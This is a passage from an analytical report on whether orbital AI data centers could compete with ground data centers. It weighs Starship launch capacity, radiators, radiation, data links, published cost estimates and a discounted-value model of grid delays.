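| Launches for 1 GW | 100 | 340–590 |
| Capacity added by 145 launches a year | 1.45 GW | 0.25–0.43 GW |
| Largest fleet those launches could maintain | 7.3 GW | 1.2–2.1 GW |

The last row assumes that satellites last five years, the low end of Johnston's estimate of chip lifespan. After five years, each new satellite only replaces an old one, so the fleet stops growing unless the launch rate rises. By Johnston's figures, Starcloud would need about 350 Starship launches a year to maintain 88,000 satellites, more than twice the number that regulators now allow for all purposes.

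SpaceX's current working rocket, Falcon 9, could deploy far less than Starship. It flew about 165 times in 2025 and carries about 17 tons of satellites per launch. If it launched only data centers for a year, it could add about 190 MW at Johnston's weight per megawatt, or 48 to 82 MW at Turyshev's. Even on Johnston's figures, 145 Starships could not match the power capacity of the generators that xAI installed in Southaven within a year.

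### Starship's progress and who else needs it

SpaceX is still testing Starship. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) has a photograph of it returning from a test flight on November 14, and Canales notes that it has reached orbit twice. Johnston expects commercial flights in 2028, but SpaceX must first show that it can reuse both stages quickly and cheaply.

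SpaceX also wants to use Starship for other work. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX wants to launch 100,000 Starlink satellites to orbit*, reports that the company has applied to launch a new generation of internet satellites weighing about 4,400 pounds (two tons) each. Launching all 100,000 would take 2,000 flights at 100 tons per flight, or nearly 14 years at the current limit on flights. Starlink already has paying customers, so SpaceX would have to expect a good return from orbital computing before giving it most of the launches.

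Amazon's production of internet satellites is now well ahead of its launches, according to Canales. In November 2026, a failure grounded Vulcan, the rocket that was supposed to carry nearly half of the satellites, and New Glenn slipped to January. Orbital data centers could face the same delays, and the usual alternative to a grounded rocket is to buy flights from SpaceX, which would be a competitor.

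SpaceX plans to launch far more often. Its prospectus sets a goal of adding 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which it says "will require thousands of launches per year." If that means fewer than 10,000, SpaceX must be counting on at least 10 MW per launch, as Johnston does. With Turyshev's weights and 100 tons per launch, the same goal would take 34,000 to 59,000 launches a year.

SpaceX's record is a good reason to take some of this seriously. Falcon 9 launches grew about 45 percent a year, from 26 in 2020 to about 165 in 2025. If Starship flies 25 times in 2028, its launches then grow at the same rate, and half of them carry data centers, SpaceX and its customers would have 1 GW in orbit by early 2032 using Johnston's figures, or between 2034 and 2036 using Turyshev's weights. The slower case would also need regulators to raise the launch limits around 2033. Starship launches could grow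 faster than Falcon 9's because SpaceX designed the whole rocket for reuse, but the growth could also start later than 2028.

### Heat, radiation and repair

Radiating the chips' heat into space takes large radiators. Turyshev calculates that 1 MW of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiator and 5,640 square meters of solar panels. A 120-kilowatt satellite would therefore need about 300 square meters of radiator and 680 of solar panels, and 1 GW would need 2.5 and 5.6 square kilometers. The radiators and solar panels have to fold up inside a rocket and open without help. Heat rejection adds weight, and so requires more launches, but it doesn't make orbital computing impossible.

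Radiation in orbit can corrupt data and wear out electronics. Shielding or spare processors can reduce the damage, but both add weight. A company may also have to test each new kind of chip for radiation resistance before it orders thousands of satellites, and AI chip makers release new designs about once a year. If the tests take a year, satellites will carry chips a generation behind those in the best ground facilities.

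Nobody can send a technician to replace a failed part in orbit, so until robots can make repairs, a single faulty pump could end the working life of several tons of hardware. Turyshev's model therefore relies on spare satellites and replacement launches. In a one-gigawatt system of 10,000 satellites, each supplying 100 kilowatts, one failure removes only 0.01 percent of capacity. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) also considers repair by robots and lists the measurements that operators would need, from coolant leaks to the force a robot uses to insert a part.

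### Data links

Every job that users send to orbit also has to travel up and come back down. Turyshev measures this burden as communication intensity:

Γ = D ÷ E

D is the data that passes between orbit and the ground, in bits, and E is the energy the computers use, in joules. A job suits orbit only if its Γ stays below what the links can sustain on average, after allowing for clouds, busy ground stations and gaps in coverage.

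Ordinary chatbot use should pass this test easily. A 500-word answer contains about 24,000 bits, and Google estimated in 2025 that a typical Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. At about 28 bits per joule, a 1 GW fleet would send down about 28 gigabits a second, which is modest for a network the size of Starlink. The satellites' health reports could take more bandwidth. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* estimates up to 690 terabytes a day for 1 GW before compression, or 64 gigabits a second. Jobs that move large files but need little computing, such as searching a video archive, are much less suited to orbit.

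Turyshev concludes that two uses are credible early on. One is processing data that satellites collect, such as images of the Earth, so that they send down only the useful part. The other is adding computers to a communications network like Starlink, which already has the links. General computing for people on the ground, which is what Johnston and Musk want to sell, works only if a job needs little communication, the satellites stay busy and last a long time, and building and launching them becomes very cheap.

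### What the Government Accountability Office expects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and technology for Congress, reached similar conclusions in April 2026. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) describes the basic parts of an orbital data center as mature but their use at this scale as unproven. Large centers would need bigger solar arrays than anyone had assembled in space, along with cooling that nobody had demonstrated. GAO also expected small centers that process data from space to be ready before large ones that train AI.

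GAO reported that developers planned to deploy "some data center satellites" by the mid-2030s, which could mean a few dozen. It did not predict large orbital data centers by then, though people sometimes cite it as doing so. GAO also asked whether the United States has enough launch sites for the fleets that companies propose.

Canales is more skeptical and expects SpaceX to build a pilot fleet at most. That may underestimate SpaceX, which has already built the largest satellite fleet in history. A fleet of several hundred satellites by the early 2030s seems quite likely if Starship works, and it would provide about as much computing as one ordinary AI campus.

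### Which ground constraints remain

Orbit removes some of the constraints on Earth, but it replaces several of them with others that grow with the size of the fleet.

| Constraint on Earth | In orbit |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Removed; launch capacity limits growth instead |
| Shortage of power plants and turbines | Removed; companies must build and launch solar panels and radiators |
| Cooling water | Removed; radiators do the job and add weight |
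| Rezoning and air permits | Removed for the computers; FCC licenses and launch-site reviews take their place |
| Local opposition | Much reduced; astronomers, rival operators and neighbors of launch sites may object |
| Repairs | Harder |
| Supply of AI chips | The same |
| Financing and customers | The same |

Not needing a grid connection is an advantage, especially for a company that would otherwise wait until 2037 for one. Each satellite can start work within weeks or months of its launch, even if the rest of the fleet is not yet in orbit. A campus on the ground can also open in stages, but usually not until its substation or power plant is ready.

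Chip supply limits this advantage. A chip in orbit can't be used on the ground, so launching satellites increases the world's computing capacity only if the chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of power or never be made. That may be true for some companies in the most crowded markets. But as long as other developers have power ready and are waiting for chips, sending the chips to their sites would put them to work sooner than building satellites.

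## Whether the time saved is worth the extra cost of orbit

A developer might sensibly pay more for satellites that start work in two years than for a campus that must wait seven years for power. How much more depends on what orbit costs, what a year of computing earns, and what else the developer could build on the ground in the meantime. Published estimates of the cost of orbit range from less than half to about eight times the cost on the ground, partly because they include different things.

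### What the cost estimates include

Chips cost about the same wherever they run, so leaving them out of an estimate overstates how many times more expensive orbit is. An online calculator by Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer, puts 1 GW in orbit at about $42.4 billion over five years, almost three times as much as on the ground, with chips excluded from both totals. Forethought puts computing hardware at $25.6 billion per gigawatt. Adding that to both totals gives $68 billion in orbit and about $40 billion on the ground, so orbit costs 1.7 times as much. The difference is still about $28 billion, which a developer has to weigh against the time saved.

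Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, priced a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips drawing 30.5 kilowatts. With today's technology, everything except the computers costs $3.1 million in orbit ($102 million per megawatt), about half of it for launch, and $382,000 on the ground ($12.5 million per megawatt). The monthly cost of these items is 17 times as high in orbit because the satellite lasts five years and the building 15, and because investors want a higher return from an unproven technology. With chips and spares included, an hour of one chip's work costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground.

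A 30-kilowatt satellite spreads its fixed costs over little computing power, so these figures are probably too high for a large fleet. Other estimates at today's prices are lower, but orbit still costs more than the ground. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* gives about $75 million per megawatt in orbit and $17 million on the ground, excluding chips. The consultancy BCG (2026) estimates that launching 1 GW would cost roughly $30 billion and that orbital data centers would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones. It doubts that they will ever compete on cost.

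Bain & Company, another consultancy, is more optimistic. It estimates that 100 MW in orbit costs about 50 percent more per kilowatt today, assuming the chips cost the same in both places, and that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. If the 50 percent applies to a total that includes chips, a $40 billion ground project would cost $20 billion more in orbit. All of that increase would come from power, cooling and housing, making them about 2.4 times as expensive as on the ground.

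Forethought estimated the five-year cost of 1 GW of computing, including chips, if launches become cheaper. It spread the cost of ground buildings and power equipment over 20 years. The ground options would cost between $36.8 billion, for on-site solar with gas backup, and $42.5 billion, for an off-grid site with enough batteries to need no backup. Orbit would cost $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter satellites, so launch prices explain only part of the difference between them.

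The latest cost paper by NASA physicist Slava Turyshev is less favorable to orbit. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports his calculation that orbit would cost 19 to 29 percent more than the ground even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The costs would be equal only if electricity on the ground rose to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the industrial price in states like Texas. Turyshev and Forethought assume similar weights, since Forethought's launch scenarios imply about 41 kilograms per kilowatt. Their assumptions probably differ more on what the spacecraft cost to build and how often the chips need replacing. Turyshev assumes the chips are replaced every four years.

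Turyshev estimates that replacing only the computers and keeping the panels and radiators in orbit would cut the weight of replacement cargo by 43 percent, but the cost of each calculation by only 10 percent, because most of the money goes to new chips.

Starcloud's figures are the most favorable to orbit. Johnston estimates that infrastructure there would cost under $5 million per megawatt, less than half his figure for the ground. Without chips, Forethought's total is that low only in its cheapest case, $4.7 million per megawatt, which requires launch at $50 per kilogram, a tenth of Johnston's break-even price. Forethought considers Starcloud's published estimates too optimistic.

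| Estimate | Orbit compared with the ground | Chips counted? | Life of orbital hardware | Launch price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCalip | $42.4 billion per GW, almost 3 times | No | 5 years | Set by the user |
| Nishball and colleagues | 4.4 times per chip-hour | Yes | 5 years | About $1,400–1,800 |
| Forethought | From 18% less to 31% more than the cheapest ground option | Yes | 5 years | $50–250 |
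| Turyshev, as told by Tomaswick | 19–29% more | Yes | 4 years for chips | $100 |
| Johnston | Less than half | No | 5–6 years for chips | Break-even at about $500 |

Failures in orbit also add to the cost. Forethought assumes that satellites lose 9 percent of their computing power a year, or 38 percent after five years, and adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips. That may be too much, because the loss averages about 20 percent over the five years, and about 25 percent more hardware would make up for it. Turyshev gets a similar result, a 27 percent increase in the cost of each unit of computing if a tenth of the satellites fail each year. If a fifth fail, the increase is 58 percent.

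### How cheap launch would have to be

Johnston's $500 per kilogram is one of several proposed thresholds for launch prices. Google has suggested that large data centers in space could be worth considering below $200. Harper (2026) argues in *The $200/kg Threshold* that launch costs at that price would no longer rule out orbit by themselves, but that whether orbit is the better choice would still depend on power, cooling, radiation and communications.

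At the same price per kilogram, launch costs can vary widely with the satellite's weight. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Elon Musk's figure of 10,000 tons per gigawatt, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion, which is small compared with the cost of a ground data center. Johnston's figure of 15 kilograms per kilowatt would raise the launch cost to $3 billion, and Turyshev's 34 to 59 kilograms would raise it to between $7 billion and $12 billion.

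In his April 2026 paper, Turyshev turns this into a test that leaves chips out on both sides:

(launch cost per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kW ≤ ground cost per kW

He puts ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, matching that would leave $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite, before paying for data links and operations. The top of his range for the ground looks high. Nishball and colleagues give $12,000 to $20,000 for sites with grid or on-site power, which lowers the budget to $300 to $500 per kilogram. Launch at $200 per kilogram would leave $100 to $300 to build the satellite, while a new airliner costs well over $1,000 per kilogram. At Johnston's lower weight per kilowatt, the budget for building and launching rises to between $800 and $1,333 per kilogram, so a lighter satellite could help as much as a cheaper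 launch.

Forethought estimates that launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today and explains how Starship could lower that. It assumes that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX reuses the booster ten times but not the upper stage, a flight costs about $41 million and carries 180 tons, which comes to $228 per kilogram. If both stages fly ten times, a flight costs $14 million and carries 150 tons, which comes to $93 per kilogram. If both fly 25 times, the cost falls to $51 per kilogram. The two lowest costs depend on reusing the upper stage, which has to survive the heat of reentry without expensive repairs.

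These are SpaceX's costs, and customers such as Starcloud may pay much more. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years, which would give SpaceX little reason to sell flights near cost.

Forethought also estimates that solar power in orbit matches off-grid power on the ground at about $250 per kilogram. A steady kilowatt takes $1,198 of panels weighing 17.56 kilograms in orbit, or $5,590 of panels, batteries and gas backup on the ground:

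($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg ≈ $250 per kg

This comparison covers only power, not radiators or the rest of the satellite. It also uses purchase prices, which don't reflect that solar panels on the ground can work for 25 years while those in orbit would be replaced after five.

Starcloud has claimed an energy cost of about $0.002 per kilowatt-hour in orbit. Compute Heat Rate, a newsletter on the economics of AI power, points out that this is the cost of sunlight on a panel already in orbit and excludes the launch. Forethought estimates $0.025 to $0.045 per kilowatt-hour with launch at $50 per kilogram. In the SemiAnalysis model, a chip-hour on the ground costs $2.37 before spares. All running costs, mostly electricity, make up $0.21 of that, so free power would save at most 9 percent.

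If launch costs fall to $100 per kilogram and Forethought is right about the rest, computing in orbit will be cheaper than on Earth, even if data centers on the ground face no delays. Until then, the time saved has to make up for the higher cost of orbit.

### A formula for the cost of waiting

Investors value a project by adding up its future profits and reducing those that arrive later. For a data center, a simple version is:

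V = e^(−rT) × [m(1 − e^(−rL))/r − C]

- V is what the project is worth today.
- T is the number of years until it opens.
- C is the cost of building it, without chips, paid when it opens.
- m is what it earns each year after paying for chips and running costs.
- L is the number of years it operates.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value to the investor.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

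The part in square brackets is the project's value on opening day, and e^(−rT) reduces it for the wait.

For illustration, this example uses a 1 GW site that earns m = $15 billion a year for L = 5 years, with a discount rate of r = 10 percent. The $15 billion matches what Anthropic pays SpaceX a year, but that rent also has to cover chips and isn't a price per gigawatt. The five years of earnings are worth $59 billion on opening day. If a ground site costs $14.5 billion, its net value that day is $44.5 billion. An orbital site at McCalip's figure of $42.4 billion has a net value of $16.6 billion on opening day, or $13.6 billion today if it opens in two years. The ground site would have to be delayed about 12 years before its value today fell to $13.6 billion.

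If orbit costs 1.5 times as much as the ground, or $21.75 billion, orbit is worth $30.5 billion today. It is then the better choice if the wait on the ground is at least just under four years, and many grid connections take longer than that. The case for orbit therefore depends more on the cost of the satellites than on how long the worst queues are.

It also depends on m. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 1 GW of AI computing brings in $12 billion to $13 billion a year. Paying off $25.6 billion of chips over five years at 10 percent takes about $6.5 billion of that each year, leaving roughly $6 billion before running costs. The table shows how long the wait on the ground must be for orbit to be worth its extra cost, changing one assumption at a time.

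| Assumption | Orbit at $42.4 billion | Orbit at $21.75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 11.9 years | 3.8 years |
| m = $10 billion | Never | 5.5 years |
| m = $6 billion | Never | 17.9 years |
| Ground site lasts 20 years, so its cost is spread over them | 13.5 years | 5.4 years |
| Investors want 15 percent from orbit | 17.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Each year of delay costs a further 10 percent of the value | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |

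"Never" means the satellites would lose money. At a cost of $42.4 billion, they need to earn almost $11 billion a year after paying for chips to break even, so no delay on the ground, however long, could make them the better investment. The last row, which is the most favorable to orbit, would apply if companies that arrived late permanently lost customers to rivals, as AI companies clearly fear.

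Two years is also an optimistic assumption for orbit. Even with satellites as light as Johnston expects, the first full gigawatt may not be in orbit until early 2032, about five years from now. That delay would add three years to both figures in the top row, making them about 15 and 7.

### When the chips can go somewhere else

Delay costs much more if the chips are already bought and sitting in a warehouse. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates this cost by charging the market rent for an Nvidia H100 chip, $2.40 an hour, for every hour before the site opens. For 100,000 chips, which need a site with a peak demand of about 131 MW, a year's delay costs $2.1 billion, or about $16 billion per gigawatt.

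In the example above, the first year's delay costs the 1 GW ground site only $4.2 billion, about a quarter as much. The formula assumes that the company buys its chips when the site is ready, so it still gets five years of earnings, only later. Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200 MW site six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, and the formula gives a similar result of about $430 million.

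The higher figure is right only for a company that cannot use, rent out, or sell its chips. But a chip can earn $2.40 an hour only if a working data center has room for it. If there is room, the owner can install the chip there, and the delay costs only the difference between the chip's earnings at the two sites. Otherwise, the idle chip could not have earned that much.

Some companies may have idle chips because they have signed contracts for delivery or can't find space for a whole cluster. But Nishball and colleagues expect the industry as a whole to have more data-center capacity than chips to fill it in 2027. A developer whose site is late should then have little trouble finding space for its chips elsewhere, at least if it doesn't need them all in one place.

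### The next-best site on the ground

To be worth its extra cost, orbit has to be better than the best alternative site a company can get on Earth, even if that site costs more than the company's original choice. Advocates often compare orbit with the most delayed projects on Earth, such as those that Space Daily describes as waiting up to 15 years for power. A company facing such a wait would look for another site on the ground before considering orbit.

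Newkirk and colleagues compared grid and off-grid power across the continental United States, counting the full rent of the chips as the cost of delay. Solar panels and batteries, which they expect to take 24 months, were the cheapest option in 85 percent of locations. When they assumed faster delivery of gas turbines, that share fell to about 55 percent, and gas was cheapest in about 35 percent. The grid was the best option mainly where power was cheap and connections were quick, as in East Texas. The study supports the orbital companies' belief that speed is worth paying for, but many developers can buy that speed on Earth.

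Power at the solar sites is expensive, at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas. Elsewhere the price depends mostly on the longest run of cloudy days. Power costs 21 cents at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy site in northern California that gets about the same yearly sunshine. These prices are for sites that use no gas and can run at full power 99 percent of the time.

The next table applies the formula to several options for the same 1 GW, with m at $15 billion. On-site gas costs $20 billion, the top of the SemiAnalysis range. The cost of the West Texas site includes an extra $6.5 billion for five years of electricity at 27 cents instead of 8 cents.

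| Option | Cost | Opens after | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid site with one of the longest waits | $14.5 billion | 15 years | $9.9 billion |
| Orbit at McCalip's cost | $42.4 billion | 2 years | $13.6 billion |
| Grid site in a slow American market | $14.5 billion | 7 years | $22.1 billion |
| On-site gas | $20 billion | 3 years | $28.9 billion |
| Orbit at 1.5 times the ground cost | $21.75 billion | 2 years | $30.5 billion |
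| Off-grid solar in West Texas | $21 billion | 2 years | $31.1 billion |

At McCalip's cost, orbit is worth more than the 15-year wait but less than half as much as on-site gas. At 1.5 times the ground cost, the differences between orbit and the two on-site options are too small to mean much. But developers can order engines and solar panels now. If orbit takes five years instead of two, even at the lower cost its value drops to $22.6 billion, about the same as the seven-year grid site. A gigawatt of solar might also take longer than 24 months, since Newkirk and colleagues modeled a site about an eighth as large. A third year would reduce solar's value to about $28 billion.

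Some companies can't move freely, because their customers are nearby or because a government wants its data kept in the country. But the same reasons usually make orbit a poor substitute. A satellite passes over any one place for only a few minutes at a time, and Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying data between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way. A London bank that can't legally use a data center in Texas may not be able to use one in orbit either.

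Orbit makes the most sense for a company that needs a very large amount of computing, has no acceptable site on the ground, and runs jobs that split easily among satellites. Few companies are in that position in 2026. The orbital companies reply that many more will be once the good sites on the ground are gone.

### If good sites on the ground run out

Musk predicted in February 2026 that within five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year. At that scale, the cost of today's alternatives on the ground may be a poor guide to the cost of the next gigawatt there. Developers will build on the cheapest sites first, and they may have to pay more for power, equipment and local consent with each new project.

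Nishball and colleagues accept that costs will rise but compare the argument to old predictions that the world would soon run out of oil. As the easy oil ran low, higher prices made other sources worth developing. They divide data centers' power supply into four layers. Per megawatt, grid connections cost $12 million to $15 million, converted bitcoin mines and other sites that already have power cost $10 million to $15 million, and on-site generation costs $15 million to $20 million. For the fourth layer, which costs more than $20 million per megawatt, the industry would have to pay for new factories to make turbines, transformers and other equipment.

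There is plenty of room on the ground to add 10 GW of data-center capacity a year. According to the same analysis, capacity outside China could rise from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, an average increase of 62 GW a year. An extra 10 GW of on-site power would cost $150 billion to $200 billion without chips, while McCalip's figure for the same capacity in orbit is $424 billion. A ground site that opens in three years would be worth more than McCalip's satellites unless its cost reached about $41 million per megawatt, twice the top of the range for on-site power. Finding sites for 10 GW in Britain would be very hard, but a company that needs that much can look elsewhere.

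The argument for orbit gets much stronger if data centers grow by 100 GW a year. Running 100 GW continuously takes 876 TWh a year, about a fifth of what the United States generates, and the country would have to add that much again every year. Gas equipment and pipelines would probably run short. Developers could turn to solar panels and batteries, but in West Texas power from those already costs more than 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price at which Turyshev expects orbit to break even. If launch costs had fallen to $100 per kilogram by then, orbit could well be cheaper than the ground power still available.

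In that case, the supply of panels would be a bigger obstacle than land. A steady 100 GW needs at least 400 GW of panels, and the world installed only around 600 GW in 2025. Those panels would cover about 2 million acres, a little over 1 percent of Texas. Orbit needs fewer panels at first, about 160 GW by Forethought's figures, but a company would have to launch four sets over 20 years, or 640 GW. Adding even a little gas on the ground also changes the comparison, since estimates for solar with gas backup are around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

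At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 100 GW of orbital computing would weigh 4 million tons, and launching that much every year would cost $400 billion annually even at $100 per kilogram. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX puts about 4 GW into orbit during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 GW is operating by the end of 2030, but Starship has to become rapidly reusable by 2027 and then fly more than 10,000 times in a year. Given Starship's progress so far, the slow scenario looks much more realistic.

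Chip supply may become the limit before power or rockets do. At Forethought's price, the computing hardware for 100 GW would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. According to Nishball and colleagues, making the logic and memory chips would take about 35 million silicon wafers, roughly twice the yearly output of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. They expect some relief between 2032 and 2034, as new factories open. Until then, the shortage leaves more time to add power on the ground.

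In the main forecast, computing in orbit costs the same as on the ground by around 2040, though it may be only about 30 percent more expensive by the early 2030s. In a second version, named after Musk, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s. That version assumes that annual additions of data-center capacity on the ground peak in 2028 and then stay low for decades. Local bans and equipment shortages could slow construction on the ground, but the makers of on-site generating equipment are still expanding their factories.
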